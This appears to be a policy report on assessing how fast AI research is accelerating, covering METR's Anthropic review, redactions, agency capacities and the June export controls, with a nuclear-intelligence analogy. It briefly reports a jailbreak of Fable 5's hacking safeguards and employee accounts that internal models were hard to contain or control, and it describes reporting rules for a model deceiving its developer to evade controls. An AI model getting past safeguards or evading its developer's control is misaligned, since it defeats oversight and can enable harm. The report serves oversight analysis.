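Anthropic also shared measurements from different stages of training, its own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model, according to METR's report, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The public evidence for this is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes models that the company has not released. METR compared the slope of the scores since October 2025 with the earlier slope:

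| Basis of the estimate | New pace relative to the old one |
|---|---|
| AECI, central estimate | 1.9 times |
| AECI, 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| AECI, range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Figures that would not surprise METR | About 1.3 to 3 times |

The range across choices of analysis is more worrying than the confidence interval. A value of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, so a sceptic who saw only the public numbers could reasonably remain unconvinced. METR's conclusion also relies on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

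METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case its own figure is probably the better guide. A third possibility is that Anthropic has sped up more than its rivals.

The result depends heavily on internal models. Adding the newest of them raised the estimate to 1.9, from 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document. Mowshowitz writes that anyone who looks only at released models can argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that progress has otherwise kept its old pace, but that argument fails once the internal models are included.

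METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration comes from AI. If the pace of progress has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the earlier pace. If the pace is only 1.3 times what it was, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.24 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025.

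Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that the acceleration may be limited to tasks that software or a language model can grade, and may not extend to messier work. Members of METR's team disagreed about some of the findings. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

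METR seems to have changed its mind in response to evidence. Mowshowitz notes that its staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it is less likely that they found a doubling because they were looking for one.

### How fast the researchers would have to be

Researchers must speed up by much more than a factor of two to double overall progress. Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted report.

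1. Capability grows through more training compute and through better algorithms. AI speeds up only the algorithms. If compute supplied a third of the earlier growth, algorithms would have to improve 2.5 times as fast for total growth to double, and if it supplied half, 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because neither the speed-up nor AI's share of it is certain.
2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from experiments. If both matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by experimental compute. With compute growing as before, labour must speed up by the square of 2 to 3, which is 4 to 9 times.
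3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, Cotra thinks that the speed-up needed to keep going might be about 10.

The second step depends heavily on the assumption of equal importance. If labour's exponent were two-thirds instead of one-half, labour would only have to speed up by about 3 to 5 times.

Anthropic staff have informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her figure. But similar reports have been too high before. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions an earlier self-reported fourfold gain and gives a low-confidence guess of 1.55 times. Its author thinks well-informed Anthropic employees would also put the number closer to 1.5 than to 4.

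Records of work avoid some of the problems with self-reports. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that this implies researchers' output more than doubled under every model he tried. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If AI writes three lines where a person wrote one, much of the increase reflects longer code rather than more work. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

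All these numbers go by the name "speed-up", but they measure different things at different times:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 1.55 times | Redwood Research's guess at how much faster Mythos made Anthropic's staff |
| About 2 times | METR's estimate of the change in overall progress |
| More than 2 times | Researchers' output, which Kwa inferred from merged code |
| 8 times | Code merged per day |
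| About 10 times | Researchers' speed-up, which Cotra inferred from overall progress |
| About 12 times | Informal reports from Anthropic's staff |

An official could quote 12 or 1.55 to a legislature as the speed-up from AI, and cite a source for either.

Cotra finds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In the simple model, this is the case where *s* stays above *d*. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but readers can't examine the analysis because Anthropic redacted it.

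### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. METR says it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

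That reason is plausible. A rival could use an estimate of how much a training method saves to decide which methods to copy, and the report argues that faster AI development is dangerous. But Anthropic would give the same reason if it mainly wanted to protect its business, and only people who have seen the missing passages can judge how much each motive mattered.

METR's table of redactions, which Bot Mutiny summarises, lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. This is close to the information anyone would need to estimate *s* and *d*. The public can partly check whether progress has sped up, but has to trust METR on whether it will keep speeding up.

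Full access might not have resolved the question either. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain. Two careful agencies could therefore publish different conclusions after reviewing the same evidence.

### The August risk report

METR also reviewed a report Anthropic published in August on the risks from automated research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

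METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers. Chan and Huamani quote METR's overall judgement that the public report "understates the level of acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but judged that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

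Though scientifically unimportant, the difference between 1.97 and 2 mattered because Anthropic had set its threshold at 2, and because readers of the public version would not have learned how close the company thought it was to that threshold.

METR had objected to Anthropic's evidence before. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and agreed with its conclusion, but found that the report did not adequately support it. The report relied on a staff survey that had too few respondents and overly coarse answer options, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. An outside reader with access to the details could find these problems without knowing anything about frontier training methods.

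### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing the risks of its models, includes a threshold for when AI dramatically accelerates progress. According to Cotra, the version in force since July 2026 sets two conditions for meeting this threshold. Anthropic must observe *or expect* progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI doing research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

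In early November, Anthropic wrote in documents for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's report came out on 5 November, and Cotra wrote the next day that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

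The policy allows this, and a threshold that includes expectations has the advantage of applying earlier. A company that waits until it has measured a doubling over a full year has already had a year of doubled progress. But an expectation is hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic could help them check it by publishing a predicted range of AECI scores for its next two models, which they could compare with the results.

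Even the observed half of the test depends on the choice of baseline. METR measured acceleration against the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when programmers were already using AI. If AI had sped up the later part of that period, the ratio to a time before AI helped much would be higher than METR's. But the policy compares progress with the fastest earlier rate, which would lower the ratio. An agency that adopted a similar threshold would have to choose the baseline years itself before it saw the data, or the company could dispute them afterwards.

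### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI has published more about success on individual tasks. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), it estimated how often its agents completed research tasks its staff gave them. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% unaided in October, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

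The odds of success nearly tripled in seven months, as the success rate rose from 23% to 46%. That rate is still low for work that has to run without supervision. If a project needs five such tasks in a row, and each succeeds independently 46% of the time, an agent will complete all five about 2% of the time. A success rate near 50% on tasks of this length also implies a time horizon of about three hours, compared with a working week on METR's tests.

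These are real tasks, which makes them more relevant than a benchmark, but staff did not assign them at random. They presumably hand over the work they expect an agent to do well, and their expectations change. The 46% figure understates the progress since March if staff have handed over more ambitious tasks as the agents improved, and overstates it if they have only learned which tasks to keep for themselves. OpenAI could find out which is happening by drawing a random sample of all research tasks each month and giving each sampled task to an agent.

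The company also reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI could have used the same chips to serve paying customers, so this is good evidence that it considers the agents useful, but weak evidence of how much research they produce. In September, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organisation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. That figure is also weak evidence of research output, because an agent can spend a whole day on an approach that doesn't work.

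### What an outsider could check

| Claim | What someone outside the company can do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled | Repeat the calculation with released models, and test internal ones if Anthropic releases them |
| AI causes about 80% of the acceleration | Very little, because Anthropic redacted the supporting evidence |
| Faster growth in training compute did not cause it | Make rough estimates from chip purchases and energy use |
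| No bottleneck prevents further acceleration | Wait and see whether progress slows |
| Anthropic expects to stay above its threshold | Compare later models with the forecast, if Anthropic publishes one |
| OpenAI's agents complete 46% of certain tasks | Very little, because the tasks come from OpenAI's own staff |
| Opus 5.5 chooses experiments efficiently | Repeat the study with new tasks and other experts |

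TasteVal is the easiest to check because it measured a released model, but it is the furthest from what happens inside a company. Outsiders mostly have to wait to check the other claims. An agency might have only a year, so a check that takes that long would come too late.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures that companies could publish regularly: how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee the AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. These would be more useful than a single large study if several companies published them in the same form every quarter. But a company could raise or lower the first measure by changing how it counts the work. If an AI writes a program in an afternoon and a person spends ten minutes choosing which program to write, AI's share is over 95% by hours worked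 but perhaps much less by importance.

The third measure is harder to manipulate because chips and electricity leave records. However, Bot Mutiny reports that midway through METR's assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it splits compute between safety and capabilities.

### Models that outsiders have not seen

In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. According to its sources, these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees no longer believe the strongest ones can be released safely. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop.

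An agency could not quantify any of this. "Far more powerful" might mean a few months or several years of ordinary progress, and employees who talk to reporters may be more worried than those who don't. But some of what they describe has independent support. Internal models at Anthropic and OpenAI produced the mathematical results of December 2026, and outsiders can check the proofs. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also says that METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a study of catastrophic risks that it published in the first half of the year.

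Over 1,300 employees signed the July 2026 letter, so it is harder to dismiss as the view of a few anonymous sources. But it is limited as evidence of how close AI is to superintelligence, because some signatories may know little about what the strongest models can do. A large AI company employs lawyers, recruiters and salespeople as well as researchers, and many researchers work on only one part of a model. An agency would learn more from private interviews with the twenty people who had used the strongest internal model most, especially if it asked them what the model had failed to do.

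### Reasons to exaggerate and to understate

When METR's report appeared, Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, in what Chan and Huamani say could be the biggest such sale ever. Investors might pay more for a company whose models help build better models. A claim of rapid progress also helps with recruiting and supports the case for the industry-wide slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for in September.

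The company also had reasons to understate its progress. A high figure could alarm the public, invite regulation and show rivals that its methods work. It would be awkward for a company to announce that it had crossed its own warning threshold while continuing to train models.

OpenAI has a similar mix of motives. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company published its figure of 3.1 agent-workdays at the same time as an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to Kahn, the essay warned of growing dangers and called for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and mandatory safety rules. A company would publish both if it believed in the danger, but also if it wanted to look powerful and responsible.

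Comparing different statements from the same company is a better way to judge whether its figures are too high or too low than arguing about motives alone. The public version of Anthropic's August report was more reassuring than the private one, while informal claims from its staff have been much higher than most outside estimates of the same quantity. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that formal documents tend to understate and casual remarks tend to exaggerate. An agency should therefore prefer records that a company made for its own use, before it knew that an outsider would read them. For example, a planning document that reserves chips for 5,000 agents next spring is better evidence of what the company expects than anything in a press release.

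Securities filings are the next most reliable source. A company can face lawsuits for misleading investors in a filing, so it has more reason to be accurate there than in a blog post. But lawyers write filings to limit liability, and a warning that something "may" happen is hard to prove false.

### Access by consent

Inside access let METR include unreleased models, look for the cause of the acceleration, and read the company's own forecasts, none of which it could do by testing released models. For an agency that wants to know whether a jump is coming, looking for the cause and reading the forecasts are more useful than running another benchmark. But neither shows how far away superintelligence is, because a company can double its rate of progress without knowing how much more progress is needed.

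Anthropic controlled nearly every step of this process. It invited METR, chose what to share, decided what the public could read, and withdrew a check that it had agreed to. METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises the redactions. The industry's small size also creates conflicts of interest. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

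Evaluations that depend on a company's consent can still produce findings the company would rather not see published, as METR's criticism of the August report shows. Anthropic plans to go further and embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. According to Chan and Huamani, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also supports giving evaluators employee-level access.

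However, a company can end a voluntary arrangement, and it has the most reason to do so when the findings are worst. If an evaluator reports every quarter for two years and then stops, the cause could be a contract dispute or an alarming result, and an agency would have no right to find out which.

Voluntary access also makes the most open company look like the most dangerous one. METR's estimate of a doubling covers only Anthropic, and the figure of 1.4 for all developers does not show whether any other company has sped up as much by using unreleased models.

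## What today's government agencies can see and have done

METR saw only what Anthropic agreed to show it. CAISI and AISI are government bodies, but they also rely largely on developers' permission, because neither has a legal right to examine a model. The EU's AI Office has had that right since August 2026, though mainly for models on the European market. None of these three agencies has the job of judging how close AI is to superintelligence, but their resources and conduct show how well they could do it.

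### Money, staff and powers

In mid-2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that CAISI had about $15 million for the year. AISI had almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff.

| | CAISSI (US) | AISI (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10–15 million | About $80–90 million | €46.5 million in start-up funding |
| Staff | Less than a third of AISI's | More than 100 technical staff, plus others | More than 125 in 2025, including lawyers and policy officials |
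| Top pay for most specialists | Just under $200,000 | About £145,000 | EU civil service scales |
| Computing power | Its own budget, plus what companies offer | Priority access to public supercomputers | Partly through contractors |
| Power to demand information | None | None | Yes, with fines |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Limited, because the law mainly covers models on the market |
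| Publication of results | Mostly stopped in June 2026 | Regular | Restricted by trade-secret rules |

CAISI's $15 million consists of a $10 million appropriation and $5 million from a federal technology fund, which is half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The appropriation is a maximum, since Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research but only "up to" $10 million of it through the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*.

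NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) lists $11.0 million for the centre and a request for $28.0 million in the budget year that began in October. The stated purpose of the increase is faster innovation and American dominance over foreign competitors, which has little to do with examining American models. In November, ABC News still gave the allocation as $10 million, about an eighth of the £66 million a year that AISI gives as its own budget. The requested $28 million would be about a third of AISI's budget.

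These are small sums for testing frontier models. OpenAI's median researcher uses about $600,000 of AI a year at list prices, so $15 million would pay for the AI use of 25 such researchers but not their salaries. Pay is a problem for all three bodies, since a leading company can offer a good researcher several times a government salary, including shares. The AI Office partly avoids this problem by hiring contractors. In 2025, it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with evaluations, including work on loss of control.

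### CAISSI's year

OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the centre since the Biden administration, and Google, Microsoft and xAI later signed testing agreements. Transformer reported that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, the section of its website about those three agreements. The centre kept testing models.

By then the agency had already lost a director. In April, the administration picked Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, who was out after four days. Transformer reports that the White House removed him, partly out of dislike of Anthropic. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder account, in which the Commerce Department chose someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring formalities. He was replaced by Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

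The White House also became involved in running the centre that month. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to co-manage it.

On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives in full. It gave several agencies 60 days to set up a review of frontier models, which works like this:

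1. The agencies develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models are covered. A developer can ask for a decision while a model is still under development.
3. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
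4. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

Every step is voluntary for the developer, and this section of the order cannot be used to create a licensing requirement. CAISI has no role of its own, since the agencies only have to consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST. The review covers only hacking, so a model could improve greatly at scientific research without getting closer to the threshold.

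A week later, officials including Cairncross told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies put the executive order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal linked this to growing concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

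That concern is reasonable, because criminals could learn which model to use from a report that a certain model can take over a company's network for $168. But AISI publishes such results after leaving out details that would help an attacker, and security staff can also use them as a warning. The pause also seems to have covered findings that are unlikely to help a hacker. In August, a letter from Ro Khanna, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), cited reports that the centre no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

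Politicians from both parties objected. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let the centre publish as much as possible, partly because its reports had exposed security flaws in Chinese models. The pause was not complete, since the joint results on Kimi K3 came out on 23 July. The centre has also issued draft guidance on how to run evaluations. But when ABC News reported on the centre in November, it had stopped publishing its research.

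Fall resigned on 20 July after about three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. The review framework was due by 1 August, and the government has kept it secret. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the records and received 132 pages in September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that officials had blacked out nearly everything except signs that Kratsios and the government's chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions.

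Agencies have good reason to keep test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train on them. The case for secret criteria is much weaker, because outsiders who don't know what result makes a model "covered" can't check whether officials treat two companies alike.

In October, Reuters reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. On 8 November, ABC News cited two former officials who said staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political appointees will soften or suppress findings. Others think the centre could gain money and prominence by being closer to the president. Both could happen, but outsiders would still find it hard to trust a better-funded centre if the White House could hold back its findings.

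### The June export controls

The government's most drastic decision about an AI model so far shows how officials use test results when they are in a hurry, though the decision was unrelated to superintelligence.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of approved organisations. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards against use for hacking. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials on 11 June and spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the same day. On 12 June, they report, the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the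 models.

Lutnick's letter arrived just after 5 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model in any country. The company couldn't verify its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone. The order even affected the NSA, which was using the latest version of Mythos, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

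The administration had several security reasons for the export controls. In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Trust was already low. Anthropic had given Mythos access to about 50 organisations beyond the 111 the government had approved, Herrera and Nolan write, citing the Washington Post. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. Some reports named SK Telecom, which denied any such link. A senior official also told Fox Business that Anthropic had responded recklessly to the government's concerns (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). Anthropic's side denies that it ever refused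 to fix the problem.

Several people had tested Fable 5 by then, or did so soon afterwards:

| Tester | When | Reported result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Before release | Approved the release | A person close to Anthropic |
| Amazon | By 11 June | Found a way past the safeguards | Amazon |
| CAISSI | Days before the shutdown | Not public | Transformer, which says this "seems" to have happened |
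| Anthropic | After the shutdown | Weaker models could do the same things | Anthropic |
| CAISSI | By 30 June | Old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong" | Anthropic |

In Amazon's report, the jailbroken model had identified some software flaws and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that all eight other models it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Officials disagreed and maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities.

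CAISSI could have helped settle this by running the same requests on Fable 5 and a few rival models and publishing the comparison. But on the day Fable 5 was released, news came out that officials had stopped CAISSI from publishing.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that makes such assessments. He also confirmed that no other agencies had conducted a review and said none was required.

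Most of the evidence suggests that CAISSI's testing did not drive the decision to impose controls, though it is possible that CAISSI reproduced the jailbreak overnight and advised Lutnick to act. The NSA had been pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, and only a day passed between Jassy's call to Bessent and the letter. Transformer concludes that CAISSI's evaluations had little influence, and that people the president listens to fought over the outcome. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* describes Fall holding technical meetings while Lutnick, Bessent and White House aides made policy. If CAISSI thought the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong, its findings were an argument against the controls, but this is weak evidence because Anthropic is the only source for CAISSI's opinion.

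Tests probably mattered more in the decision to lift the controls. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and CAISSI tested it. On 26 June, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. But Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had also been pressing the Commerce Department to reach a deal. Outsiders can't tell how much the test results influenced the decision.

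The government acted within a day of hearing about the possible danger, much faster than any new law could have. If this was a false alarm, it lasted 18 days and disrupted a product that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Such speed would help an agency worried about superintelligence, but it depended on a legal power that may not apply. Companies mostly provide AI models through remote access, which export-control rules don't cover, according to experts consulted by Reuters. The letter was also the first use of this power over emerging technologies under a 2018 law. A company with less to lose from a conflict with the White House might have challenged the letter in court.

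After the episode, the review looked much less voluntary. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the route in the June order. Anthropic has since promised the government earlier access to its most important models and their safeguards, help from its technical staff, and computing power for tests. DW reports that officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. American testers may therefore now have better access than their formal powers would lead one to expect. But a company that gives access to stay on good terms with an administration may expect favours in return, and a different administration may not ask for access.

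### AISI's access and influence

AISI has no power to demand a model, delay a release or fine anyone. Its access depends on agreements with companies, which have been fairly generous. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI several versions of the filters that guard against misuse, as it explains in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. The testers found a range of weaknesses, and Anthropic used the findings to improve the filters. In November, AISI had access to GPT-6.2 Astra with its hacking safeguards disabled before the model was released to the public.

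Transformer compared what the two institutes had contributed to companies' published safety documents in mid-2026. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Fable and Mythos both listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found, but none that CAISSI had found. That suggests AISI does more useful testing, although CAISSI may have reported findings that the companies were not free to publish.

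AISI also has more influence within its own government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency. The National Cyber Security Centre issued a public warning to British organisations based on AISI's result for GPT-6.2 Astra. CAISSI's results did not visibly change anything in June, even within its own department.

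AISI can tell a developer that its model is dangerous, tell ministers, or publish a report, but it cannot stop the developer from releasing the model. It would also be in a weak position if a company refused to let it test an internal model, because there would be no released version to buy access to. AISI is part of a government department whose ministers want AI companies to invest in Britain. It has published unwelcome findings, including an account of its own agents attacking real organisations, but no law prevents a minister from blocking such findings in future.

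### What the EU's AI Office may demand

The AI Office has the powers that AISI lacks. Under the AI Act, it can proceed in stages:

1. It can ask a company for the documents the Act requires and for any other information it needs to check compliance.
2. If that isn't enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. It can demand access through the company's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code, and it can appoint outside experts to do the work.
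3. The Commission can require the company to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the European market.

A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A scientific panel of independent experts can also send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the Act's criteria for systemic risk. The alert doesn't force the Commission to act, but it lets experts outside the Commission start the process. Someone who thought a model was dangerously close to superintelligence could bring the evidence to the panel. The Act has no category for superintelligence, so the panel would have to present the evidence as a kind of risk the Act recognises.

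It is unclear whether the Office has used any of these powers. They had been in force for only four months at the start of December 2026, and the Act doesn't require the Office to announce a request for information. The powers' main weakness for judging how close a system is to superintelligence is that the Act largely exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market. If a company in San Francisco used its strongest model only for its own research, the Office might have no right to examine it.

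### What companies must report to California and New York

California's SB 53 is one of the few laws that cover developers' internal use of their AI models. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally. They must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes the risk that a model evades its developer's control and contributes to mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

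Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception clearly raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Reports of such deception are useful for judging how capable internal models have become.

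However, the companies write the assessments themselves, and the emergency office can't test models to check them. The reports are also exempt from the state's public-records law. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about a millionth of the $965 billion at which investors valued Anthropic in May (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

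New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish their safety plans and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Neither state requires a company to report how fast its models are improving or how much of its research is now done by AI.

### No published verdict on superintelligence

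None of these bodies appears to have published a judgement on how close any system is to AGI or superintelligence. AISI has come closest, by comparing models with human experts in particular fields. CAISI has mostly compared models with one another. The Pentagon's steering committee on AGI isn't due to report until January.

The three main agencies do unevenly on the five conditions for a credible assessment:

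| Condition | CAISSI | AISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures the right thing | Poor: mainly security threats and competition with China | Fair: also tests how well models work without human help | Fair: may consider autonomy and learning, but the benchmark is today's best models |
| Enough access | Fair, and probably better since June | Good for models near release, uncertain for others | Strong for models on the market, weak for internal ones |
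| Independent | Poor: the White House has removed a director and restricted publication | Fair: publishes unwelcome results, but has no legal protection | Fair: can fine companies, but is part of the Commission |
| In time | Up to 30 days before release | Often only days before release | Notice within two weeks once a company knows a model will cross the compute threshold |
| Record that others can score | Almost none since June | Partial: published estimates for hacking | None yet |

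AISI has the best overall record. Its advantages come from money, skilled staff and permission to publish, all of which a government can provide without a new law, though a British minister could also withdraw them without one. The AI Office's powers are harder to remove because they are set out in legislation, but the Office has not yet shown that it can run a difficult evaluation.

Timing is a problem for all three, because even 30 days before release may be months after a company has started using a model for its own research.

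## How governments judged closeness to nuclear weapons

No AI agency has published a judgment about superintelligence whose accuracy can be checked, but governments have been estimating how close other countries were to a nuclear weapon for about eighty years. Many of these estimates are now public, and official inquiries have explained some of the errors. The Soviet, Iraqi and Iranian cases are among the best documented. These cases may make the record look worse than it is, because governments rarely hold inquiries into estimates that turned out right. Still, the commission that investigated the failure of American intelligence on Iraq found that intelligence on North Korea and Iran was not much better, according to the Arms Control Association.

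### The Soviet bomb

In October 1946, American intelligence analysts expected the first Soviet atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they thought mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible one (Steury, 2005, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*). They gave the same dates on 24 August 1949, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb five days later. A declassified paper dated 20 September, three weeks after the test, still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date (Burr, 2009).

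In July 1948 the analysts thought the first Soviet bomb was probably five years away, but it came 14 months later. Other well-informed people were further off. Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, predicted 20 years, and President Harry Truman thought the Soviets would never build one, according to War on the Rocks.

Soviet secrecy left the analysts with little direct evidence, so they estimated progress from inputs, above all uranium. Pre-war geological surveys showed that the Soviet Union had very little high-grade ore. The United States and Britain had bought up foreign supplies, and Western governments restricted exports of equipment. The analysts concluded that a shortage of uranium would hold the programme back. They also assumed that each remaining stage would take the Soviets at least as long as it had taken the Americans.

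Both assumptions were wrong. The Soviets used low-grade ore, some of it from Urals deposits that the analysts didn't know about. According to Burr, spying on the American project saved the Soviets a year or two, though the CIA still believed in 1950 that the spying had not helped them. The Soviets also knew that a bomb would work, which the Americans had not known when they started.

The analysts had evidence that the Soviets were not short of uranium. A source at a German chemical plant reported that the plant was sending the Soviets 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, while the whole United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for that much calcium was making uranium metal, and the quantity implied far more uranium than the analysts thought the Soviets had. They noticed the contradiction in June 1947 but trusted the geological surveys. Steury suggests that analysts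 with a scientific background may have been uncomfortable with evidence from spies. None of the roughly 80 estimates the office wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb.

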